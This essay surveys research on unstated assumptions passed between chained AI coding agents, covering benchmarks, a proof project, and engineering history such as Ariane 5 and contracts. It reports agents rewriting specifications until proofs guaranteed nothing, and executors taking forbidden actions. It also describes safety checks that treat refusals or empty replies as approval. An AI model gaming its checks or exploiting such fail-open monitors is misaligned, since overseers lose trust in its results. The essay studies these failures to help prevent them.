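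The evidence for this reading is mixed. The link between team layout and falsehoods was statistically significant only for Llama. The researchers also designed a different task for each layout, so layout was not the only thing that varied. The search for exact labels could also have missed constraints that an agent obeyed without naming.

### What the receiver can see

The simplest explanation for acceptance is that the receiving model has nothing to compare the artifact with. The executors in Sun and colleagues' experiment could not open the policy record, and nearly all recognised the blocker once the researchers restored the missing information.

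Limited access doesn't fully explain why the next model accepts an assumption, though. The agent that dropped the rule about approved sources had it in its input. Pandey's agents had access to both sides of a contradiction and mostly acted without mentioning it. The shop's implementer could have read the library's documentation. Being able to check an unstated assumption helps only if the agent has some reason to check it.

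### What the prompt tells it to trust

Many prompts give the receiving model a reason not to question the handoff. Sun and colleagues told their executors to treat the handoff as authoritative, to use the fallback if the handoff contained a clear blocker, and to continue if it contained only a caveat. Part of the 85.2% rate of forbidden actions therefore comes from executors following instructions. When the researchers changed those instructions but kept the handoffs identical, nearly all of the forbidden actions disappeared. This is stronger evidence than exists for the other explanations, although the new prompts also displayed the proposed action and possible fallbacks, which may have contributed to the drop.

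Developers have good reasons for telling an agent to trust what it receives. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project in which Claude Code agents helped prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. Early on, the project kept each function's specification and proof in the same file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing useful. The researchers then moved specifications and proofs into separate files, which made clear to the agents what they should leave alone.

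An agent that reinterprets its specification can do as much damage as one that never questions it. The xv6 researchers could treat their specifications as fixed with some confidence because they were heavily involved in designing them. When a model writes the specification and nobody reviews it, an instruction not to change it preserves the model's guesses along with the user's requirements.

### Shared defaults

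A receiving model may also accept an assumption because it would have made the same one. Models learn from overlapping web text, and developers train them with similar objectives and methods. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites these as likely reasons why different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, a tendency other researchers have called an "Artificial Hivemind".

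The effect is easiest to see when one model does the same job repeatedly. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave coding models the same task many times and ran the resulting programs to see whether they behaved alike. One task was to find the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The models always took this to mean the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

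Across three standard collections of programming tasks, models settled on a single wrong behaviour for about 3%, over 10% and 32% of tasks. With deliberately vague versions of the second collection, the share rose to over half. Some of the cases in the original collections may be plain mistakes rather than readings of an unclear request. Either way, asking the same model again would have given no warning, and an implementer running on the designer's model would probably not flag the designer's choice as odd.

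Using a bigger model from the same family as a backup may not help much. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a small Llama model kept recommending software packages that don't exist, which is a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. The researchers gave a much larger Llama model 85 cases that the small one had failed, and it failed 71 of them. The two models often invented the same names, such as "fastyaml". The researchers recommend using a backup model from a different family but did not test this.

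*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that models from different developers also make the same mistakes. It compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design.

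Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But the reason two models share an error matters little in a pipeline. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked as correct.

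It seems natural, then, to have a different family of model check the work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models and found only a small benefit. They looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate of joint acceptance is

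*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because they make similar mistakes.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average within model families, they would both accept 9.8% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, this would fall to 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model accepted only 10% of false claims, the joint rate would be 4.2%, so a more accurate checker would help more than a less correlated one.

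Gorbett and colleagues found similar rates of joint acceptance within and across model families. When they used one method of reading each model's verdict from its internal activity, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family. The models in the study judged fixed claims independently, whereas a reviewer in a pipeline has already read the designer's version and might well be less independent.

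True-or-false claims are also only a partial stand-in for assumptions. Two models that share a default can produce parts that fit together, which is useful when the default suits the user. If their defaults differ, the parts might not fit, which would reveal the gap, but only if the implementer makes its own choice before reading the designer's.

### What listeners take for granted

People often accept unstated assumptions from each other, and conversation would be tedious if they didn't. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979), a paper in the philosophy of language, illustrates this with the remark "all Fred's children are asleep", which takes for granted that Fred has children. If nobody had mentioned children before, the listeners usually don't protest. They add the assumption to what they treat as given. Lewis called this accommodation and said it happens "provided that nobody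 objects".

In conversation, saying something that requires an assumption is often enough to make that assumption shared. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, but setting off after three doesn't change the count to four.

In another of Lewis's examples, someone with authority over another person tells them that something is allowed, and it becomes allowed. A designer has some authority of this kind. When it writes "up to three times", three becomes the project's limit, and the implementer is right to accept it. But the same line also assumes that resending a charge is harmless. That depends on the payment provider, so accommodating the assumption doesn't make it true. Because one instruction contains both the decision and the assumption, an implementer that defers to the decision can easily accept the assumption too.

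None of the experiments here shows that models accept assumptions for the same reasons people do, although the human writing they learn from contains a great deal of accommodation. One response in Mazumder and colleagues' benchmark is at least consistent with accommodation. The planted falsehood was that two services communicated on port 8080, and an agent planning the firewall asked whether the traffic on that port ran in both directions. One human annotator took this for doubt, but the researchers counted it as acceptance because the question assumed that the port was right. A pipeline that counts questions as a sign of scepticism would make the same mistake as the annotator.

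Lewis's condition also assumes that the listener can object. A person who knows that Fred has no children can say so at once. An implementer often has nobody to tell, and may have only a specification and an instruction to finish.

### Starting again with a fresh agent

In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents make implicit decisions about the goal and its constraints as they work, and that people can't realistically review all of these decisions, especially when one agent coordinates many others. Once an agent had made a bad assumption, the task was hard to finish, and it was often unclear why.

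To fix this, they had the agent write a status document at a suitable point, then gave it and the project's files to a new agent with an empty context. They checked the document for hidden assumptions themselves and also asked the new agent to explain the state of the project, the problems and its own plan. This often revealed the assumption that had been blocking progress. They report this from their experience on a 102-day project, without a comparison group.

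This is consistent with the points above, even though a fresh start is itself a handoff, because a new session loses whatever the old one never wrote down, including bad assumptions as well as good reasons. The researchers also had the new agent explain itself to people who knew what they wanted before it continued.

A fresh start helped much less with assumptions already built into the work. Agents readily wrote new specifications and proofs, but when Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked them to revise existing ones, the agents needed careful supervision to keep from falling back on the original design. An agent that starts with an empty context can still pick up the old decision from the files it has to read.

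Writing an assumption down did not guarantee that anyone noticed it, either. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the documents for all completed work, expecting everything to be done. The agent replied that one part was not. The theorem about surviving a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about what a crash would do to the user's files. An agent had recorded this in the project document, in one bullet point of a long list of technical details that the researchers had not read to the end.

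## How much failure in chained AI software work comes from inherited assumptions?

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the falsehood or weakened the handoff, so the results don't measure how much ordinary work fails because of inherited assumptions. Measuring that requires letting agents make their own mistakes and then build on them. Several recent benchmarks do this by giving an agent a series of requests on the same code.

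Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, the agent started a fresh session with only the new request and the code left by the previous session. Code was therefore the only thing handed from one session to the next. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour and everything the earlier requests had established. The agent never learned the result, and the next request followed whether or not the tests passed.

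The ten models in the study completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop is expected because each chain contains twenty requests. If an agent had a 95% chance of completing each request and mistakes never affected later requests, it would complete all twenty about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. In the rest of the 51%, an agent made a mistake but the final code still passed.

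The headline figures therefore don't show that inherited mistakes cause harm. To show that, researchers have to run the same request on different starting code and compare the results.

### What an uncaught mistake costs the next request

Cuadron and Gupta made this comparison with five of the models. On average, the models failed the next request 18 percentage points more often after a mistake nobody had pointed out than after a request that had passed. This counts only failures of the next request's own tests.

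Some of those requests were harder to begin with, because difficult requests tend to cluster. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta also had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' own code.

| Model | Failed after a request that passed | Failed the same requests from the developers' code | Failed after an uncaught mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
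| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison. By that comparison, the inherited mistake lowered results by 9 to 19 points, although the difference for Fable 5 was small enough to be chance. Mistakes usually stayed in the code. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

The models in this experiment stayed in the same conversation after the mistake. Three of them also tried the next request in a fresh session on the same faulty code, and did about as well or slightly worse. Fresh starts worked better in the xv6 project, but people there questioned the new agent first.

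### Why the agents missed their mistakes

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this hardly helped. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests for the new request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a request will usually write tests that repeat the same misunderstanding, as the tester did in the shop example.

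Review by another model didn't help much either. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models' judgments were right 53% of the time on average. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. These three also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. This fits the earlier evidence that a model is a poor judge of choices it would have made itself.

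Cuadron and Gupta saw a larger effect when they told the agents that verification had failed and allowed one round of repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Repairs also broke other things, so the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed rose by 3 to 9 points. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as after a request that had passed. This may partly be selection, since the mistakes that agents managed to repair were probably the easier ones.

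With the bare message, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 each repaired about 30% of their mistakes in one round. When the message also named the failing tests, they repaired about 46%.

The message was always right because it came from tests based on the project's real history. A pipeline has no such source when nobody has settled the question. In the shop example, the owner could have said that double charges were wrong, but only after thinking of them or hearing from an angry customer.

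### Is messy code to blame?

Long chains may also run into trouble because agents write clumsy code that is hard to build on. If that were the main problem, their code should be a worse starting point even when it works correctly.

Cuadron and Gupta tested this with eleven models. Each model attempted requests starting from its own earlier code, which had passed all the hidden tests, and again starting from the developers' code. The models scored an average of 1 point worse on their own code, with results ranging from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The comparison probably leaves out some of the hardest cases, because it includes only those where the model's earlier code passed. Depending on the model, 9 to 22 of the 140 projects contributed nothing to the comparison.

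*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with shorter chains. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted every later task twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with their own. Over 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

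Nearly all of that drop came from code that was already broken. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code failed at least one earlier test, and agents solved the new task 7.6 points less often than when they started from the developers' code. In the remaining cases, after Pan and colleagues removed a few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

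*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Its method, CodeThread, removes the code inside selected functions of a real project and has an agent write a replacement. If the replacement passes the project's existing tests, the agent then works on a real issue from that project twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the human version. Agents resolved fewer issues with their own version in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

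| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Cuadron and Gupta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a row | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eleven, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Success on agent code that passed its tests, relative to human code | −13.1 to +6.2 points | +2.7 points | −3.6 to +0.8 points |

The models Patel and colleagues used are older, which may explain part of the disagreement. The follow-on issues in their study also depended closely on the rewritten functions, while chained requests can be more loosely connected than they look. In BOBA-Bench, only 29% of requests used a function, class or module that the previous request had introduced. *FeatureArc* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, in which the stages of a single feature request behaved largely as independent tasks.

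Another reason may be that tests can miss differences in behavior between the agent's version and the human one. Patel and colleagues found that when the two versions checked inputs or handled errors differently, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. Standard measures of complexity didn't predict which version would cause trouble. For example, a human function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Both pass the existing tests, so the difference stays in the code until a later task depends on it.

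Such a difference meets the first three conditions for an unstated assumption, because the request left the choice open and the choice affects behaviour. Patel and colleagues did not record whether the agent had mentioned the choice.

BOBA-Bench may contain fewer such cases because Cuadron and Gupta removed some of them. They dropped 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when it started from its own earlier code but passed it when it started from the developers' code. They reasoned that these tests relied on details of the developers' solution that the requests never specified. That is a fair reason to exclude a test from a benchmark, but later work in a real project often relies on details that nobody specified.

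The evidence is therefore fairly strong that untidy code is not the main problem. The evidence is weaker on whether it is safe to build on code that has passed its tests, because tests catch an assumption only if they check the behaviour it affects.

### Mistakes, lost information and assumptions

The figures above combine failures from unstated assumptions, forgotten requirements and ordinary bugs, because a hidden test fails the same way in all three cases.

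Pan and colleagues give a partial breakdown of the cases where the agent started from code that was already failing. In 28%, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the later session inherited missing work rather than an assumption. In 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly. In 26%, names were missing or functions took the wrong inputs, and the remaining 9% were unclear. Assumptions could account for some of the incorrect behaviour, missing names and wrong inputs, but so could ordinary mistakes.

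One of their cases shows how hard it can be to tell an inherited assumption from an inherited bug. An agent had to add a function to a library so that it could read a patch, a description of changes to a file, from text. The developers had treated the text like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent had to make another part of the library accept text. It found its own earlier code, copied the line splitting, and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. The later session clearly relied on the earlier choice without questioning it, but whether that choice was an assumption or a bug depends on whether the request had settled how to treat line endings.

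In another case, the agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has some names that Python 2 used. The developers defined the old names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used the old names, and 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version. A count of inherited test failures would miss this case, because no test was failing when the last task began.

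Information can also get lost when one agent instructs another. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, had models build AI agents for simulated businesses. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviewed the customer and studied the systems, then wrote instructions for a coding agent that saw nothing else. In about 10% of builds, those instructions left out the exact names of input or output fields.

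This is lost information, but it may lead directly to an assumption, because a coding agent without the field names has to make some up. The 10% covers only one kind of detail, and one that is easy to check, so the total loss is probably higher. The strongest models didn't have this problem. Claude Opus 5 scored higher in this harness (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%), with similar token use.

A larger gap came before the handoff, when Opus 5 drew out just 65% of the requirements from simulated customers, who gave a broad description and revealed details only when asked. A builder has to guess at the rest, so this gap is a more likely source of unstated assumptions than the missing field names.

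Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) also found omissions in an older study, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. They gave agents written requirements for 50 Python projects and had them build each project from scratch. The best agents met about half of the requirements. Agents failed mainly by leaving out requirements and checking their work poorly, rather than by writing incorrect code. These omissions are not unstated assumptions, because the agents had the requirements in writing. Today's models may omit fewer requirements.

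### Attempts to isolate the share

Cuadron and Gupta come closest to a direct count. They had a model assign a cause to each of 4,787 failed requests in BOBA-Bench. This first pass put "unverified assumption" in a leftover category with syntax errors, edits to the wrong file and gaps in knowledge. The whole category made up 4.4% of failures.

A second model then re-ran 1,733 failures that the first had attributed to the benchmark or left unlabelled. In the combined results, unverified assumptions account for 19% of failures, second only to breaking existing behaviour (31%).

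Most of the increase from 4.4% to 19% probably comes from 795 failures in which the second model classified the hidden test as stricter than the request or contradicting it. The leftover category is too small to explain the increase. When the test was stricter, the request had left something open and the agent had settled it differently from the developers, which is what an unstated assumption would look like. The agent may have done nothing wrong in the cases where the test contradicted the request.

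The 19% is therefore a rough guide at best. In an earlier check, two models chose the same label for only 55% of failures. The label also describes only why a request failed, so it doesn't show whether the agent disclosed the assumption or whether a later request failed as a result.

Causes can also overlap. The most common failure was breaking existing behaviour, usually something from an earlier request in the same chain. In one example, GPT-5.6 added three decorators to a library for command-line programs. Each decorator, a marker placed above a function, registered that function as a command. The request required two of them to work when used alone, and they did.

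The next request was to make the three work together. The new session looked for earlier behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators had only just been added, and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that those two no longer worked alone. This failure is labelled as broken behaviour, but the session had also made an assumption, because the code didn't show that anyone had asked for the feature.

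Patel and colleagues provide the closest figure for harm that reaches a later task. They had a model examine failures in which the agent's earlier code had changed how the program checked inputs or handled errors, and the model traced the failing test to that change in 20.6% of them. The figure covers only one type of choice, in code from older models, and is not a share of all failures.

Pan and colleagues based 137 of their 300 instructions on commit titles, the one-line summaries that developers attach to a change, which may leave out details. When all earlier tests also had to pass, building on the agent's own work lowered scores by 12.3 points on those tasks and 15.5 points on the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that vague instructions make inherited problems worse, because the comparison sorts tasks by how vague the current instruction is, and an inherited assumption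 would come from an earlier instruction.

Benchmarks like these also probably contain fewer unstated assumptions than ordinary work, because their designers try to remove gaps from the requests. In BOBA-Bench, three models had to agree that each request covered everything its hidden tests would check, and the requests averaged about 600 words. By contrast, the Upwork clients in SWE-Clar left out requirements that were critical to the job.

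Inherited faults of all kinds seem to be common. A single uncaught fault seems to make the next request more likely to fail, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points in the best comparison. Unstated assumptions probably cause a substantial minority of these faults, but the available figures are too indirect to support a percentage.

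## What does software engineering teach about assumptions at interfaces?

Human programmers had this problem long before language models wrote code. Engineers divide a large program into modules that different people can write separately, and usually describe the connections between modules by listing what passes between them, such as function calls and shared data. In 1971 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that such a list leaves out most of what matters. *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, a paper he wrote a few years later, repeats his 1971 definition of the connections as "the assumptions which the modules make about each other".

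By this definition, a programmer can safely change a module only in ways that keep the other modules' assumptions about it true. A programmer who doesn't know those assumptions can't tell which changes are safe. Colyer's *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a summary of the 1971 paper, adds that early decisions are the hardest to change because other parts of the system rely on them. In a pipeline of models, the designer makes the earliest decisions.

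Modules can also depend on behaviour that nobody promised. A developer of the data-storage system Hadoop described an example in a comment on Colyer's summary. Several threads of a program could safely write to the same Hadoop file at once, although the Java specification didn't require this. HBase, a database, relied on this behaviour and broke when Hadoop's developers added encrypted files that didn't support it. The developers often learned of such dependencies only when users complained.

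Parnas believed that good programmers use whatever they know about a module, so he advised giving them a precise description of its visible behaviour and withholding its code. He compared writing that description to walking a tightrope, because programmers can't write an efficient program if they have too little information and will build on details that may change if they have too much. In a reply to Colyer, Parnas stood by the advice but complained that developers had followed only half of it, hiding the code without taking the time to describe the interface.

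As with software interfaces, the specification one model hands to another often omits what the implementer may safely assume. A session that inherits only code instead, as in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, has no record of which behaviour anyone meant to keep.

Parnas tested the approach in a class in 1971, where 20 students each wrote one module of an indexing program from its specification alone. Five failed to meet their specifications. The other 15 modules could be combined into 192 versions of the program. Graduate students who didn't know how the modules worked inside tested 25 of these versions, and all 25 ran successfully. Precise descriptions can replace a lot of conversation in a small program. But when Parnas and a colleague moved on to operating systems, the same kind of specification made a module look far more complex than it was.

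### Parts that work alone but not together

*Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes an attempt to build a system called Aesop mostly from existing software. The team chose four packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting messages between tools, and a tool that generates the code one program needs to call functions in another. Other projects had used all four, and the source code was available. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was slow and hard to maintain.

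Garlan and colleagues traced almost all the trouble to conflicting assumptions. Three of the packages had their own main loop, the code that waits for events and decides what runs next, and each worked only if its loop was in charge. The database blocked tools from using the same data at once because its developers had expected tools to work independently, but Aesop's tools needed to cooperate. The messaging system's developers had expected every tool to have a graphical interface, so even a compiler had to include code for drawing windows.

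Each of these choices made sense for a package on its own, and a list of the package's functions would not have revealed it. Garlan and colleagues recommended writing such assumptions down, but they expected this only to expose mismatches earlier, not to remove them. Documentation often gives the conditions for calling a function, but it has no customary place for a remark like "this package expects to control the main loop". In 2009, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom published a second article called *Architectural Mismatch*, subtitled "Why Reuse Is Still So Hard".

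### Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault began in software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, a requirement carried over from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 didn't have. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down, just after its backup, which ran the same software, had done the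 same.

The engineers had considered this kind of failure and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, believing that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no justification for this decision in the source code, and the volume of other documentation hid the decision from reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so a reader of that document could not have compared the new flight with the old limit. The full-system tests used simulated output instead of the real units, as the shop's tester used a simulated payment provider.

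NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A program on the ground calculated the effect of the spacecraft's small thruster firings and wrote the results to a file for the navigation software. It wrote them in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software treated a push of 44.5 newton-seconds as a push of 10. It therefore calculated the wrong trajectory.

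The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board found that the interface specification defined the format and units of the file, and that the data did not follow it. The loss therefore resulted from a broken requirement, not an unstated assumption. But the navigators still relied on the unchecked assumption that the data met the specification. According to NASA (2009), the project never confirmed that the software met its requirements, and the team failed to recognise the problem despite signs of it in several anomalies during the flight.

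A format check would not have caught the error. It can confirm that a field contains a number, but 10 is a valid number in both pound-seconds and newton-seconds. Adding a field for the unit would help only if the sending program filled it in correctly, since a mislabelled file would also pass. To catch the error, someone has to compare the number with something outside the file, such as a separate calculation of the same thruster firing.

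The same is true of the structured formats, such as JSON, that developers often require at a handoff between models. A field that reads "resend_on_timeout: true" passes a format check whether or not resending is safe.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposed writing such conditions into the program. In his method, called design by contract, each operation has a precondition, which the caller must ensure is true before the operation starts, and a postcondition, which the operation must ensure is true when it finishes. An invariant is a condition on an object, such as an order, that must be true before and after every operation on it. The program can check these conditions as it runs.

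A contract also shows where a fault lies. The fault is the caller's if the precondition is false, and the operation's if the precondition was true but the postcondition is false.

A contract for the shop's payment retries might look like this:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The order is unpaid, and the shop has stored an idempotency key for it that no other charge uses. |
| Postcondition if the result is "paid" | The provider took the full amount exactly once. |
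| Postcondition if the result is "declined" | The provider took nothing. |
| Postcondition if the result is "unknown" | The provider took the full amount at most once, and the shop has marked the order for checking. |
| Invariant | The order's key and amount never change, and every charge request for the order carries both. |
| Required of the provider | Requests with the same key count as one charge. |

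The important result is "unknown", because without it a programmer has to record a timeout as either "paid" or "declined", as the designer did.

The shop's program can check part of this contract as it runs. For example, it can block a request that lacks the stored key. If no reply arrives, it can't check whether the provider took the money only once, so it would have to query the provider later.

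### Combining two contracts

Parnas had already suggested a way to prove that a large system is correct, by listing for each module what it must guarantee and what it expects of the others. Assume-guarantee reasoning turns this into a rule for combining two components, *M*₁ and *M*₂:

1. *M*₁ guarantees *A*.
2. *M*₂ guarantees *G* whenever *A* holds.
3. Therefore, *M*₁ and *M*₂ together guarantee *G*.

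In the shop example, *M*₁ is the payment provider and *M*₂ is the shop's retry code. *G* is the result the owner wants, that a customer pays at most once per order. *A* is the designer's assumption that the provider treats all requests for an order as a single charge.

The second premise is true, because resending requests would be harmless if the provider merged all requests for an order. The first premise is false, because the provider merges requests only if they carry the same key. The passing tests supported only the second premise, because they used a simulated provider in which *A* was true.

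Adding the key repairs the argument. Let *K* mean that every request for an order carries the same key:

1. The shop's code guarantees *K*.
2. The provider guarantees *A* whenever *K* holds.
3. The shop's code guarantees *G* whenever *A* holds.
4. Therefore, the two together guarantee *G*.

This works because the shop's code can guarantee *K* whatever the provider does. If the shop promised to send the key only once the provider had begun merging requests, each promise would depend on the other, and both sides could keep their promises by doing nothing. In the version the pipeline built, the first step fails because the implementer attached no key.

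### Would a contract have saved Ariane 5?

In a 1997 article, *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer argued that the conversion should have had a precondition giving the largest value it could accept, and that this would probably have exposed the fault. Any competent team that reused the code would have checked whether every call met the precondition, and would have found that Ariane 5's did not. Testing with the checks switched on might also have caught the fault. They didn't rely on checks during the flight, since the need to save computing time would probably have ruled those out.

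Ken Garlington, an aerospace software engineer, replied that a contract might not have exposed the fault. The engineers had concluded that the value couldn't become too large, so they might not have written a correct precondition. Even with one, a reviewer would have needed to know Ariane 5's trajectory to see the problem. Tests that left out the real hardware units would not have triggered the check. If a check had failed in flight, the software would still have needed a better response than shutting down.

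Garlington's points about testing and flight fit the Inquiry Board's findings well. Jézéquel and Meyer are more convincing about review, because a precondition would have shown everyone who read the code that a limit existed. We can't know whether a reader would then have asked for the trajectory.

A contract contains only the conditions somebody thought to write. Someone on the Ariane project had at least thought about the limit, but nobody thought about double charges in the shop's pipeline, so nobody would have written a condition to prevent them. Even the table above has a gap, because it doesn't account for payment providers deleting old keys. If the shop resent a charge after the provider had deleted that charge's key, the provider could treat the request as new and charge the customer again, although the shop had met every condition on its side.

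### Contract tests and decision records

Consumer-driven contract tests address the tester's mistake more directly. The team that uses a service writes examples of the requests it will send and the replies it depends on. A tool builds a stand-in for the service from those examples, and the team tests its own code against the stand-in. The team that runs the service then replays the same examples against the real service, and a test fails if the service doesn't meet an expectation.

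The shop's tester did only the first half of this. If the pipeline had sent two identical charges without a key to the provider's test system, the result would have been two payments. A large payment company is unlikely to run every shop's tests, but a shop can usually run its own in the provider's test environment. The tester would still have had to include a repeated charge.

An architecture decision record is a short document, usually stored with the code, that explains one significant design decision. Michael Nygard popularised the format in 2011, with headings for context, decision, status and consequences. The Ariane 5 team could have learned which values to check again from a record of why the Ariane engineers left three variables unprotected. But people write these records for decisions they know they are making, and the shop's designer may never have noticed it was making one.

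### Contracts around a model's reply

Once developers have checked an ordinary function, they can usually rely on it, because its code determines what it does. But a model's reply can vary between calls, so the calling program has to check every reply. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well programs do this in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI. It covers 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

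Of the models' outputs, 48% either ran as code or helped determine what the program did next. Of those, 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect. In six systems, models passed text to other models in chains of up to 12 steps.

Weng and colleagues sorted the conditions programs place on their calls into three levels of assurance. The last column applies these levels to the shop.

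| Level | How the program enforces the condition | If an agent made the shop's charges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | It tells the model about the condition and doesn't check. | The prompt says to reuse the key on every resend. |
| Checked in code | It tests for a violation and rejects or repairs it. | The program rejects a resend without the original key. |
| Impossible to violate | It gives the model no means of breaking the condition. | The model's only charging tool attaches the key itself. |

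Of the conditions that programs applied in the request, 67% appeared only in the prompt. Some of these would be hard to check, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but others would be easy. One trading system asked its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checked only that the reply contained a tool call.

Missing conditions are harder to study, because a check that nobody wrote doesn't appear in the code. Weng and colleagues therefore had one AI agent describe what each call site had to achieve, without saying how the code did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to work out which conditions the call needed. A third extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results at every step.

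They kept the second agent away from the code because "an analyst who reads the code first tends to inherit its omissions". The shop's reviewer was in that position. At a handoff, someone could likewise ask a model what a specification should settle before showing it the specification. This wouldn't catch everything. All the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a condition that model always misses could also be missing from the list of needed conditions, unless a human reviewer added it.

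By this standard, 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met all the conditions they needed. Of the 2,699 needed conditions, 63% had a gap. Most often the program enforced the condition only in some cases (39%), and for 15% it had nothing corresponding to the condition. Gaps were most common in conditions on replies (72%), although programs enforced 97% of the reply conditions they had in code.

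Weng and colleagues explain that programs mostly check a reply's form, such as whether it parses, but also need to check its meaning. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. An optional safety check in Gemini CLI asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy, and allows the action if the reply is empty or unreadable.

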